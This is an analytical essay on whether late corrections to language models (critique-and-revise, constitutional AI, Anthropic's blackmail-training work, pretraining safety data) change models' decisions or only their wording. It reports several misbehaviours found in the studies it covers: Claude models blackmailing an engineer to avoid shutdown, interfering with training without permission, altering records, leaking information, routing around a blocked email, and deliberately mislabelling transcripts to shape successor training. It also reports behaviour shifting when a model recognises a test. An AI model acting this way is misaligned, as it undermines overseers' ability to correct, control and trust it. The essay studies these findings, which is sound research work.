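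They also ran their tests on four released safety-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and none showed a separation as large as in the constructed models. Qwen2.5-7B showed the clearest sign of weakness, complying with 16 of 60 harmful requests when steered in the harmful direction and 8 when steered in a random one.

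## Asking a model to criticise and revise its own answer

A developer can ask a model to find the faults in its own answer and rewrite it, whereas preference training relies on somebody else's judgement of the model's answers. This correction is always late, because it starts from a complete draft. But the model reads the criticism before it writes the new answer, so the correction can also affect its internal states.

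### How constitutional AI works

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known version of this method in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They wrote 16 short principles, the "constitution", and started from a model trained only to be helpful, which often complied with harmful requests.

In their example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then tell the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. The model writes in its critique that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. The researchers next tell it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and it now advises against hacking and warns of legal trouble. Bai and colleagues ran four rounds of critique and revision on each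 of 182,831 such requests, picking a principle at random each time.

They then paired each revised answer with the original request, leaving out the draft and the critique, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on these pairs. They also mixed in ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful.

The last stage resembles RLHF, except that an AI model, rather than people, judges harm. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a harmful request, and another model estimates how likely each is to be better under a given principle. Bai and colleagues trained a preference model on these estimates, together with human judgements of helpfulness, and used its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning.

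The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, but its revisions were still generally less harmful than its drafts. Large models did about as well when the researchers asked for a revision without a critique, though critiques helped small models. A good revision is therefore weak evidence that a model has worked out what was wrong with its draft.

### One revision, two uses

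Suppose a manager asks the hiring assistant which of two applicants to interview. It recommends the younger one, saying the older one would struggle with new software. The manager tells it to check this answer for unfair assumptions. It replies that nothing in the older applicant's résumé suggests she would struggle with software, then revises its answer to recommend her because she has more relevant experience.

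If the company uses this revision once, one manager gets a better recommendation. The model's weights stay the same, so a second manager who asks the same question in a new conversation will probably get the original draft. The criticism has affected only

P(answer | question, draft, critique)

which is the probability of an answer given everything earlier in that conversation. Training on the revised answer without the draft changes a different probability:

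P(answer | question)

The model then learns to recommend the more experienced applicant in its first answer, before anyone has criticised it.

Training on a bad revision can also carry its flaw into later answers. If the assistant had deleted the remark about software but still recommended the younger applicant, training on that revision would teach it to make the same unfair choice without revealing the reason. The quality of the revisions therefore matters even to a developer who only wants them as training data. Anthropic's work on blackmail by its Claude models helps to answer the separate question of whether such training changes later decisions.

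### The superficial self-correction hypothesis

In *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024) proposed that models correct their own moral faults only superficially. They studied the 7-billion-parameter version of Mistral, an open model without safety training, and gave it general instructions, such as to avoid bias and stereotypes in its answer.

The study used three benchmarks. Winogender tests gender bias in the choice between "he", "she" and "they". The BBQ questions in the study give too little information to answer, so the right choice is to say that they can't be answered. In RealToxicity, the model has to continue a text without toxic language. The instructions improved results on all three. On the two multiple-choice tests, the whole gain came in the first round, while toxicity kept falling for several rounds.

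To see what had changed inside the model, Liu and colleagues compared its internal states with directions that represent toxicity or bias. In the early layers of the 32-layer model, the states with and without the instructions were hard to tell apart. They diverged starting at layer 15 for the multiple-choice tests and layer 23 for RealToxicity. Even then the gap was small. The states scored between about 0.98 and 1.03 on the toxicity scale, which runs from 0 to 2 (lower is better).

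The researchers also looked separately at the attention heads and the feed-forward layers (blocks of neurons that many researchers regard as a model's store of knowledge). Over successive rounds, the output of the attention heads moved away from bias and toxicity on all three benchmarks. In the multiple-choice tests, the output of the feed-forward layers moved towards bias, and from the second round it was worse than with no instruction. On RealToxicity it ended up only slightly better. Liu and colleagues conclude that the instructions offer a shortcut, in which the model connects the words differently and reaches a better answer but still retrieves the same immoral knowledge.

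A prompt can't change a model's weights, so any prejudice stored in them remains. The measurements can only show how strongly the model uses that prejudice. The feed-forward measure is also a poor guide to the model's choices, because on the multiple-choice tests it became worse than the baseline while the answers stayed better than the baseline.

The revised texts are more persuasive evidence. In 87% of 300 RealToxicity cases, the responses changed in a similar way from round to round, and the model tended to add milder text while often keeping the toxic phrase. One response reported that the footballer Hope Solo had called the Swedish team "a bunch of cowards". Later versions repeated the insult and added that many people found it insensitive. This is less than a surface correction, since the offending words are still there. But the sentence reports someone else's insult, and adding context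 to it is reasonable.

These are early results from one small model, and much larger models may revise differently. A follow-up paper, *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), examined training data meant to improve moral self-correction and found that the data works through shortcuts in how the text is constructed. It also reports that models can recognise that their output is immoral but struggle to identify the cause.

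### Why a superficial method might still work

If self-correction leaves so much unchanged, its success needs an explanation. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which grew out of their 2024 paper *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs*, tries to explain that success by the model's uncertainty. For open-ended tasks, uncertainty means how much the model's possible answers vary in meaning. For multiple-choice questions, it depends on how the model divides its probability among the options.

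They repeated moral instructions over many rounds with Zephyr, a version of Mistral 7B trained to follow instructions. Uncertainty fell and performance levelled off, after one round on questions about social bias and after about six on toxic text. Their explanation is that the instructions activate a moral concept, which makes the model more certain and its answers more stable. In simplified form:

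P(answer) = P(answer | moral) · P(moral) + P(answer | immoral) · P(immoral)

Suppose the model gives a fair answer 90% of the time when the moral concept is active and 20% of the time when the immoral one is. If the two are equally likely, it gives a fair answer 55% of the time. An instruction that raises the probability that the moral concept is active to 90% brings this up to 83%. The model can improve this much without identifying what was wrong with an earlier answer.

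The formula is a general rule of probability and would hold for any pair of concepts, so it can't show that self-correction works this way. As evidence, the researchers report that changes in the internal measure of toxicity between two rounds predicted with 83% accuracy whether uncertainty had fallen. They call the relationship causal, but the prediction shows only that the two change together. Both also tend to change as the rounds go on, so the prediction may work only because the internal measure indicates which round came later.

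Liu and colleagues think their explanation supports the superficial hypothesis, because the model uses only knowledge it already had. But a correction can change a decision without adding knowledge, so their argument has the same gap as the superficial alignment hypothesis of Zhou and colleagues.

In another experiment, the researchers inserted immoral instructions at rounds 2, 5 and 8. The model's internal states immediately moved towards toxicity, even though the earlier rounds had contained only moral instructions, so the corrections did not last. But these states changed with each new instruction, whereas the argument about late correction describes a decision that stays fixed while the text changes.

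The experiment also involves less late correction than its name suggests. The first instruction came with the question, before the model had answered. On the questions about social bias, the first round produced the whole gain, so the result shows only that asking for fairness in advance helps. The 2024 study has a similar problem, because its baseline was a separate run rather than a draft that the model then revised.

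### Whether a small shift can be a deep one

The case for calling self-correction superficial depends heavily on the gap between 0.98 and 1.03. The 2025 study describes this kind of measure as a cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two directions. If the toxicity figures are distances from the non-toxic direction, they correspond to angles of about 89° and 92°. A value of 1 means the model's state is at right angles to that direction, so even the worst state was close to neutral on this measure.

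Liu and colleagues treat it as a weakness that the instructions didn't bring the measure close to zero. But a state would reach zero only if it pointed entirely in the non-toxic direction. No useful internal state could do that, because it also has to represent the subject of the sentence, its grammar and the next word.

Whether a shift of 0.05 in the cosine is large depends on how much the measure normally varies. If a state has a length of 100 units, that shift moves it 5 units along the direction. This is a big change if toxic and harmless texts usually differ by 6 units, and a trivial one if they differ by 60.

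Two findings from the 2024 study suggest that small shifts can matter. When the researchers put the correct answer in the instruction, the model answered every question correctly even though the measure of bias in its states remained substantial. They also trained a classifier on small differences in the measure across layers to predict whether a second instruction would fix an answer that the first had left wrong. Its predictions were correct between 88% and 98% of the time, depending on the type of bias.

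*Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such shifts directly in six models with roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters. Each model wrote a complete answer and then revised it, and the researchers averaged the difference between its internal states for the two texts. They then added this average difference to the model's states on new prompts, without asking for a revision. In all six models, this reduced toxicity more at the best settings than the revision instruction had.

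The shift that comes with a revision can therefore change behaviour by itself. This result is the best of those from several layers and strengths, and part of the shift may come from processing milder text. Even so, the result undermines the inference that a small change in states means a superficial correction.

These corrections also came late, after a finished draft. Nearly all the improvement came with the first revision. The average toxicity score of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.573 to 0.191 after one revision and to 0.154 after four. The models followed instructions to revise in the other direction just as readily. When Qwen2.5-7B was told to make harmless text offensive, its score rose from 0.017 to 0.778 in one round. It was following instructions in both cases, and these results give no evidence that it had any commitment to the moral ones.

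A low toxicity score can also be misleading when it reflects the wording of a passage far more than the violence it describes. In one example, the prompt had the narrator punch someone with "child-sized temples", and the model's first completion added a kick. The revision replaced the kick with the victim's panicked struggle, and the toxicity score dropped from 0.9751 to 0.0013, even though the passage still included the punch from the prompt.

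### What revised answers can't reveal

In *Statutory AI*, Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026) measured how much critique and revision can achieve without training, using French criminal law as the constitution. A classifier first assigned each request to a theme such as fraud, violence or discrimination. Each model answered the request, criticised its answer against the relevant articles of the penal code, and revised it once. For comparison, the same models went through four rounds of critique and revision in the style of constitutional AI.

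The researchers used 1,000 requests designed to get past safety training. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-5 classified as harmful.

| Model | Original answers | After constitutional AI revision | After Statutory AI revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |

These reductions are large, and a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found similar ones. Most of the harm of a fraudulent letter is in its text, so replacing the letter with a refusal before the user sees it corrects that response completely. This changes more than the wording, because the model has gone from complying to refusing.

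The advantage of legal texts over constitutional principles is less certain. The instruction for the legal revision also banned harmful content "even in a fictional or creative context", which may explain part of the advantage. The table may also count some merely unhelpful answers as harmful. The judges scored each revision mainly on harm but also marked down answers that were much less useful, and for every model and both judges, the share of harmful answers is exactly 100% minus the share that passed this combined test.

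Because Delage and colleagues judged only the outputs, nobody knows whether the models recognised the harm or just became more cautious when told to check for it. A model's internal states might still make it likely to comply, so a follow-up question in the same conversation could bring the harmful content back.

The gap matters more when a model can act. Suppose the hiring assistant also sends interview invitations. It might write a fairer assessment after being criticised and still invite the younger applicant. A judge who reads only the assessment would record a success. A researcher would have to check who received the invitation to find out whether the decision had changed.

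### Deciding whether to revise

The procedures described so far have the model revise its draft whether or not the draft needs it. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide first whether to revise. The model reads a set of principles, writes a draft, and briefly considers which principles it could follow better. It then writes "KEEP" or "REVISE", and writes a full critique and a new answer only if it chose to revise.

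Bell and colleagues first trained five models to imitate examples of this procedure, most of them written by GPT-4.1, and then used reinforcement learning to improve the results. They tested the models on principles that had not appeared in training. An AI judge preferred the trained models' answers in 66.8% to 86.9% of comparisons with models that were prompted to follow the same procedure but had not received this training.

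The trained models, however, rarely kept a draft. The four models for which Bell and colleagues give rates revised between 91.2% and 100% of their drafts. Many of the test prompts were designed to conflict with the principles, so a high rate is understandable, but a model that revises every draft isn't really selecting which ones to revise.

The reward helps to explain this. For revision, a model gains a point if the judge prefers the new answer to the draft, gets nothing for a tie, and loses up to a point if the new answer is worse. Keeping the draft always scores zero. If revisions succeed half the time and fail a fifth of the time, revising earns an average of at least 0.3 points. So even when a draft is good enough, the model does better by trying to improve it. A small penalty for long responses discourages revision, but evidently not enough.

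Some of the advantage over prompting came from revising more often. When both versions of Olmo-3.1-32B revised, the judge preferred the trained one 58.6% of the time, which is within the margin of error of an even split. Across all prompts, it preferred the trained one 84.5% of the time. For Tulu-3-8B, the figures were 82.9% when both versions revised and 86.9% across all prompts, so that model's revisions had themselves improved.

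Unlike constitutional AI, Reflect-Reasoning includes the draft in its training examples, so the model learns to write a first answer and then correct it. The reward also encourages better drafts by comparing them with those of the original model. But an application that acted on the draft before the revision arrived would benefit little from the correction. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn to produce final answers that score well with the judge but don't follow from the reasoning it shows.

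### The pull of the first draft

A model revising an answer usually has the draft in its prompt, and the draft can influence what it writes next. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models hard problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, sometimes with an incorrect solution included. They instructed the models to check that solution before writing their own. Including the incorrect solution still typically lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points.

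The effect varied greatly between models. On a set of hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one incorrect solution cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 51.9% to 17.5%, but GPT-5's only from 88.8% to 88.1%. On the 2025 problems, GPT-5's accuracy fell by about six percentage points. Stronger models have been released since, and they may be even less affected.

Cheng and colleagues studied how the incorrect solutions influenced the models using the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24. The models' new attempts were closer in structure to an incorrect solution when they had seen it first. Telling the models that the solution was wrong didn't remove the effect. GPT-OSS-20B did badly even when it had correctly judged for itself that the solution was wrong, though two Nemotron models largely recovered in that case.

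The incorrect solutions came from three of the open models, so most of the models were reading another model's mistake and had no earlier decision to defend. The text alone was enough to mislead them. This counts against premise 3, that the decision doesn't depend on the text. It also suggests that an overseer may get a better answer by deleting a bad draft and having the model start again than by asking for a revision. In a related test, GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate as it repeatedly revised its own solutions, while a majority vote among independent attempts became more accurate.

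Other experiments found that models change their draft answers too easily and are poor at telling which ones to change. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) tested five ways of asking for a revision on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Averaged over 11 models, all five lowered accuracy. The neutral wording lowered it least, while more forceful requests to switch answers increased harmful changes more than helpful ones.

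Revisions may also drift towards what the model would have said without the original answer. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), people and models revised predictions of ratings on the film site IMDb. Models nearly always made other models' predictions worse. They improved most human predictions, but only because those were less accurate to begin with, so moving them towards the model's usual guess helped. People rarely made predictions worse on balance, whether the predictions came from people or models. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) found a similar drift in style. When a model revised a text repeatedly, the text quickly settled into a form typical of that model. This form was clearer and more concise but kept the same technical meaning, which is the kind of surface correction a writer wants for a scientific paper.

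Training can help a model make better use of its first draft. *ReVISE* (2025) trained models to check their first attempt and refine it if necessary. This worked better than either stopping at the first attempt or discarding it and writing a new one.

Most of these experiments used questions with a known answer, so they don't show how strongly a draft affects moral judgements. In constitutional AI, the model writes each revision with the draft in view, so removing the draft from the training data afterwards doesn't remove its influence on the revision. If the hiring assistant's draft put the younger applicant first, the revised assessment may keep that order and give a better-sounding reason for it. A developer could check for this by having the model answer the same question under the same principle without seeing the draft, then comparing the two rankings before training on either.

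## How Anthropic corrected blackmail behaviour in Claude

Training on revised answers might change a model's later decisions, or only how it answers similar questions. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from blackmailing people in tests. One experiment isolates the effect of rewriting finished responses before training on them, and measures that effect by the model's behaviour in a very different situation.

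### The fictional dilemmas

In 2025, Anthropic tested models from several companies in fictional situations where the model worked as an agent that could act by itself, for example by sending emails. In one situation, the model's instructions give it the goal of serving American interests. It reads in the company's emails that a man named Kyle is about to shut it down permanently, with the approval of the company's leaders, and that Kyle is having an affair. The model can threaten to expose the affair unless he cancels the shutdown. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that earlier Claude models resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, with Claude Opus 4 having the highest rate.

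These models already had the concept of blackmail. In one transcript, the model wrote that using personal information as leverage "could be considered blackmail", then reasoned that being shut down would end its ability to serve American interests, and went ahead. A correction therefore had to change how the models acted on what they knew.

Researchers call such tests honeypots because they offer the model a tempting way to misbehave. For most comparisons, Kutasov and colleagues averaged the results of three honeypots, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs. It had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so its pretraining data couldn't have included descriptions of the test.

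### Why the models misbehaved

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. Safety training might have rewarded the behaviour by accident. Training for other purposes, such as coding, might have produced it as a side effect. Or it might have come from pretraining and survived safety training. They settled on the third. Nearly all of the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, so it had little practice at behaving well as an agent. They think the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI often go.

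Several results fit this explanation. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if its safety training were partly tied to the name. When Anthropic ran a reduced version of its post-training on a smaller model, misbehaviour fell only slightly and soon levelled off. Anthropic also added tool descriptions to ordinary safety conversations and varied the instructions. Although the model never needed the tools, it improved somewhat faster on the honeypots than it did with the original conversations.

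The case against the second explanation is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues point out that misbehaviour kept falling during reinforcement learning, which it shouldn't have done if that training were the cause. But they used only training tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the experiment could not show what training on code or mathematics does.

If the third explanation is right, the original safety training failed because it didn't cover the relevant situations. Hofmann and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why dialect prejudice survived feedback training, which contained no relevant examples. In both cases, giving the same training earlier might have left the same gap.

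### Training on good behaviour in similar dilemmas

The obvious fix was to train Claude on situations like the tests. The researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of dilemmas in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competing system. They collected the model's own responses, used a language model to discard any that chose the unethical option, and trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the rest, or 30 million tokens. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Selecting responses with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well, perhaps because that model evaluated these situations poorly.

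Next, they changed how the model wrote the responses. They added a paragraph to its instructions. The best version told it to admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted the paragraph before training, so the training examples contained only the dilemma and the response. This reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and increasing the training set to about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

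Anthropic's shorter account describes these responses as rewritten, but according to the full paper, the model wrote them with the extra paragraph already in place. The drop to 3% is therefore not evidence about late edits.

The two sets of responses reached the same decisions but explained them differently. In one plain response, an AI that assesses damaged boats weighs safety against speed and briefly declines to sabotage a rival system. In one of the better responses, an AI facing an unfair performance comparison says that altering the data would falsify records, lists its ethical obligations, and plans to object through proper channels. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training works better when the examples include good reasons as well as good actions. These reasons appear in the responses themselves, because the researchers had switched off the model's separate thinking.

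Training on the plain responses may also have had less effect because the model already tended to write such responses, so there was little to change. The added paragraph produced responses that the model was less likely to write without it.

Training on the test-like dilemmas did not improve results on Anthropic's automated assessment, which looks for many other kinds of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider this kind of training risky, since it removes a warning sign while leaving most of the problem in place. The correction was narrow, but it wasn't a surface correction, because the model did stop taking the harmful actions in the tests.

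Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same pattern. After Anthropic trained it on dilemmas of this kind, its blackmail rate dropped to nearly zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the 4.6 models, which had no such training. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. However, Haiku 4.5 was also trained on dilemmas similar to the test, so its perfect score is weak evidence of a broader improvement.

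### Advice to people facing dilemmas

In the most efficient training data, the user faces the dilemma instead of the model. The user has a reasonable goal, could reach it by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and asks Claude for advice.

One user is responsible for a power grid's cybersecurity. Staff must approve any automatic defence that could affect more than 10% of the network, and recent attacks have moved faster than staff can respond. The user asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to pick a number and says the operations teams and company leaders should decide. It asks why an earlier automatic response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests ways to speed up approval without giving up human control. Nobody in the conversation threatens Claude, and it has no actions to take.

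Training Sonnet 4 on three million tokens of such advice reduced its misbehaviour in the honeypots to about 1%, matching the result from 85 million tokens of dilemmas that resembled the test. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of the automated assessment. The improvement therefore carried over from giving advice to taking actions, and from one set of temptations to a broader set.

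After this training, the model could still think of blackmail. In one transcript of the Kyle scenario, it listed five options, starting with threatening him. It rejected that option as manipulative and chose to accept the shutdown, noting that the company's leaders had approved it. In that run, the model still knew blackmail was possible but was not committed to it. A single transcript can't establish this, but the low blackmail rate across many runs also supports it.

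### The effect of rewriting finished responses

To produce the advice data, the researchers took Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave, and divided it into sections. For each section, Claude wrote a user's question, improved it, and answered it with added instructions to follow the constitution. Claude then read the whole conversation alongside the section and rewrote the finished answer to fit that section better. As in the original constitutional AI procedure, only the rewritten answer went into training.

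Kutasov and colleagues then left out individual steps to see which ones mattered. When they skipped improving the questions, the trained model misbehaved 2% of the time, which is within the margin of error of the full procedure's result. When they skipped the final rewrite, it misbehaved 19% of the time. Before training, Sonnet 4 had misbehaved 22% of the time, so training on the unedited answers achieved very little, even though Claude had been instructed to follow the constitution when writing them.

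This is the paper's most important result for the argument about late correction. Each rewrite changed only a finished text, but training on the rewrites changed whether the model blackmailed people in a setting where it had a different role and tools to act with. The training also came late, after Anthropic had finished Sonnet 4.

The researchers used Sonnet 4 to produce the training data because Opus 4 was more prone to this kind of misbehaviour. Sonnet 4 itself misbehaved in about a fifth of the tests, yet training it on answers it had written and revised nearly eliminated the misbehaviour, so the correction did not need a better-behaved model as a teacher. When shown the constitution, Sonnet 4 could recognise a better answer than the one it had just given. Training made it act on that ability without being shown the constitution.

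The experiment doesn't show that correcting an answer late has any advantage over writing it well the first time. Training uses only the final text, so the same words would have had the same effect if Claude had written them in one attempt. Kutasov and colleagues expect newer models to be able to combine the writing and rewriting steps. They don't publish a draft next to its revision, so it is unclear whether the rewrites mainly changed the advice or the reasons given for it.

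The comparison between 3 million and 85 million tokens has a related problem, because only the advice data went through the final rewrite. Before that rewrite, the advice data left misbehaviour at 19%, compared with 3% for the better test-like responses. Much of the apparent advantage of advice may therefore come from more careful editing. The researchers got similar results when they repeated some comparisons with 8,000 conversations in each dataset, but matching the number of conversations doesn't control for differences in their quality.

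### Documents about the constitution and stories about AI

If examples with reasons work better than bare examples, a fuller description of the character behind them might work too. Kutasov and colleagues generated blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other documents that discussed the constitution and resembled ordinary pretraining text. They also generated fictional stories in which an AI behaves admirably. They trained a base model on this material and then on a small set of ordinary conversations, so that it could act as an assistant.

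Training on a large set of documents with an emphasis on stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is much higher than Sonnet 4's 22%, probably because these models had received little safety training and because the figure covers only blackmail. Many of the stories described ordinary but difficult conversations in which the AI set boundaries, dealt with self-criticism or stayed calm, with narration explaining its thoughts. The stories were not about blackmail or similar temptations. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological themes mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked as well.

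A model trained this way might learn to recite the constitution without following it. To check, the researchers compared many trained models. Those that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and blackmailed less. But the models had received different amounts of document training, so more training could have improved all three results separately. The fall in blackmail is better evidence that the documents affected behaviour, since the constitution doesn't mention these tests.

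One result looks more like a surface correction. The trained models gave different answers when asked what they thought than when asked what Claude thought. Kutasov and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model had not fully adopted the Claude character. The gap remained after the researchers added high-quality examples that followed the constitution, and it was still present in Claude Opus 4.5. These models seem to have partly learned facts about Claude as if Claude were someone else. But a model's reports about its beliefs are a weak guide to its actions, and Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the blackmail-type tests despite the gap.

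### Whether the improvement lasts

Later training can undo a correction, so the researchers prepared four versions of a smaller model and put each through reinforcement learning. One had received only ordinary fine-tuning. The other three had trained first on the constitutional documents and then, respectively, on ordinary fine-tuning data, examples of harmless behaviour, and conversations about the model's values. The versions that started out better aligned remained so throughout, as measured by the honeypots, questions about the constitution and the automated assessment.

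The reinforcement learning in this experiment rewarded harmlessness, so it pushed in the same direction as the earlier training. A harder test would be to reward something unrelated, such as solving coding problems by any available means. The paper says its methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

All of this evidence comes from one company, and mostly from its small and medium-sized models. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) also reports that document training substantially reduced such misbehaviour, but Kutasov co-supervised that work. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found no substantial difference in its chat and agent tests between models trained on aligned documents and models trained on misaligned ones.

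### Behaving well because it looks like a test

A model might also pass a honeypot because it recognises that it is being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment in which researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested. Its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* puts the rate at roughly 8% and concludes that the tests had measured this awareness instead of alignment. That conclusion is too strong, because the model still behaved well in more than nine runs out of ten. But the intervention only partly removed the awareness, so the rate could be higher in a situation the model believed to be real. Some of the old tendency had survived the correction and could reappear in different circumstances.

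Sonnet 4.5 is one of the two released models that Anthropic trained on test-like dilemmas, which may have taught it what such tests look like. Training on conversations about power grids seems less likely to do that. Kutasov and colleagues do not report the same intervention on the models they trained on advice, and they did not use probes or steering to find out what the training changed inside those models. Their evidence that the correction was more than superficial is behavioural, since it carried over to unfamiliar situations and changed the models' actions.

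Seven months after their paper, another Anthropic researcher wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey's assessment is compatible with the advice experiment, which shows that a late correction can carry over widely, not that most do. The first attempt by Kutasov and colleagues, which used 10,000 examples of correct behaviour, fits Lindsey's description well.

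### New failures in summer 2026

Anthropic has used the improved methods on every Claude model it has released since Opus 4.5. In July 2026, Lynch and colleagues published a study that looked for other kinds of misbehaviour in these models and several competing ones, using simulated workplaces.

In one scenario, an AI company asks the model to run a training procedure that the model has objected to on ethical grounds. In another, the founder of a failing company wants help hiding a $35,000 payment from investors. In the third, a company publishes a misleading safety result and tells the model to drop the matter. The table shows how often Claude models interfered with the training without permission, altered records to protect the founder, or sent confidential information outside the company, in 20 runs each.

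| Model | Interfered with training | Altered records | Leaked information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Opus 4.7 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Whenever the Claude models interfered, they told the team what they had done. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11 of its 20 runs, and DeepSeek V4 altered the founder's records in all 20. These numbers are not a valid basis for ranking the models, because the researchers searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models as they went.

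The leaks also don't include a subtler case. In one run, Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors about the misleading safety result, and the system blocked the message. Opus then gave a nervous junior employee the evidence, told her which outside channels a human could use, and helped her word a question she posted to researchers at other companies. It repeatedly told her she didn't have to act.

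The most striking failure occurred when Claude judged other models. Lynch and colleagues showed it transcripts in which a Claude model refused to help with mass surveillance or with experiments designed to distress AI systems, and asked whether the model had followed its operator's instructions. The correct answer was no. When told that developers would use transcripts labelled non-compliant to train future models not to refuse such requests, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When told that developers would instead use transcripts labelled compliant for this training, it was wrong only 3.3% of the time. With an explicit option to decline, it still chose the wrong label in 16.7% of cases. A stricter definition of compliance reduced the errors to about 7% even without that option.

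The researchers chose transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to care about, which partly explains why other companies' models made far fewer such errors. Even so, the results make the success with blackmail less clear-cut. The earlier models did harm to reach a goal or avoid being shut down, while these judges gave false answers to protect behaviour they considered right. Training a model to reason about ethics might encourage such answers, though Lynch and colleagues did not test what caused them.

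Kutasov and colleagues used Claude to rewrite the answers they trained on. A model that will mislabel a transcript to influence its successors might also distort a rewrite for the same purpose, and training would then carry that distortion into later decisions as effectively as it would a good edit.

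## Safety training earlier or later in a model's development

Anthropic changed Claude's behaviour after the model had finished its main training. A critic of late correction could accept this and still argue that the same training would have had a deeper effect if it had come earlier. On this view, a model forms its habits in pretraining, and later training can only hide them. If so, when two models get the same safety data, the one that gets it earlier should behave better, and its good behaviour should be harder to remove.

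Few experiments can cleanly test the effect of when safety training happens. Pretraining a model several times is expensive, and introducing safety data earlier usually means the model also sees more of it.

### Safety data at different points in pretraining

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested when to introduce safety data. They pretrained small models (1.7 billion parameters) on 600 billion tokens of web text, mathematics, code and synthetic text. Models began receiving safety data at the start, after 20% of the tokens, or after 60%. Until then, each model saw only text that had passed a safety filter. Another model saw only this filtered text throughout.

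The researchers made the safety data from harmful web pages. They had a language model rewrite many of the passages to keep the useful facts but explain the danger, and turn the worst ones into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request and says why. In one set of runs, they also scattered a special marker through harmful text so that the model being trained learned to predict the marker in such text.

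The marker allows a second way of generating text, called SafeBeam. In ordinary decoding, the software picks each token at random from the ten most likely ones. SafeBeam instead develops ten possible responses in parallel and discards the half in which the model assigns the marker the highest probability of coming next. It therefore selects responses using the model's own estimate of harm, which affects ordinary decoding only if the model has learned to act on it.

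The table shows which starting point gave the safest models.

| When tested | Ordinary decoding | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Against optimised attack strings | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

Starting immediately was best in only three of these eight comparisons, all with SafeBeam. With ordinary decoding, delaying usually helped, although starting immediately also did fairly well after the training on mathematics. Right after pretraining, the model that had seen only filtered text was the least safe. Evidently, keeping harmful material away from a model throughout its development doesn't teach it what to avoid.

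By one measure, earlier training produced deeper changes. Sam and colleagues trained probes to tell safe from harmful text using the models' internal states. The probes worked best on models that had received safety data from the start, especially when the data included the marker. Yet under ordinary decoding these models were often not the safest. Their internal states distinguished harmful text more clearly, but the models could still write it. The studies of toxicity and prejudice found the same gap between knowledge and commitment. SafeBeam narrows the gap by discarding responses that the model associates with harm. The earliest training therefore helped mainly by making correction during writing more effective.

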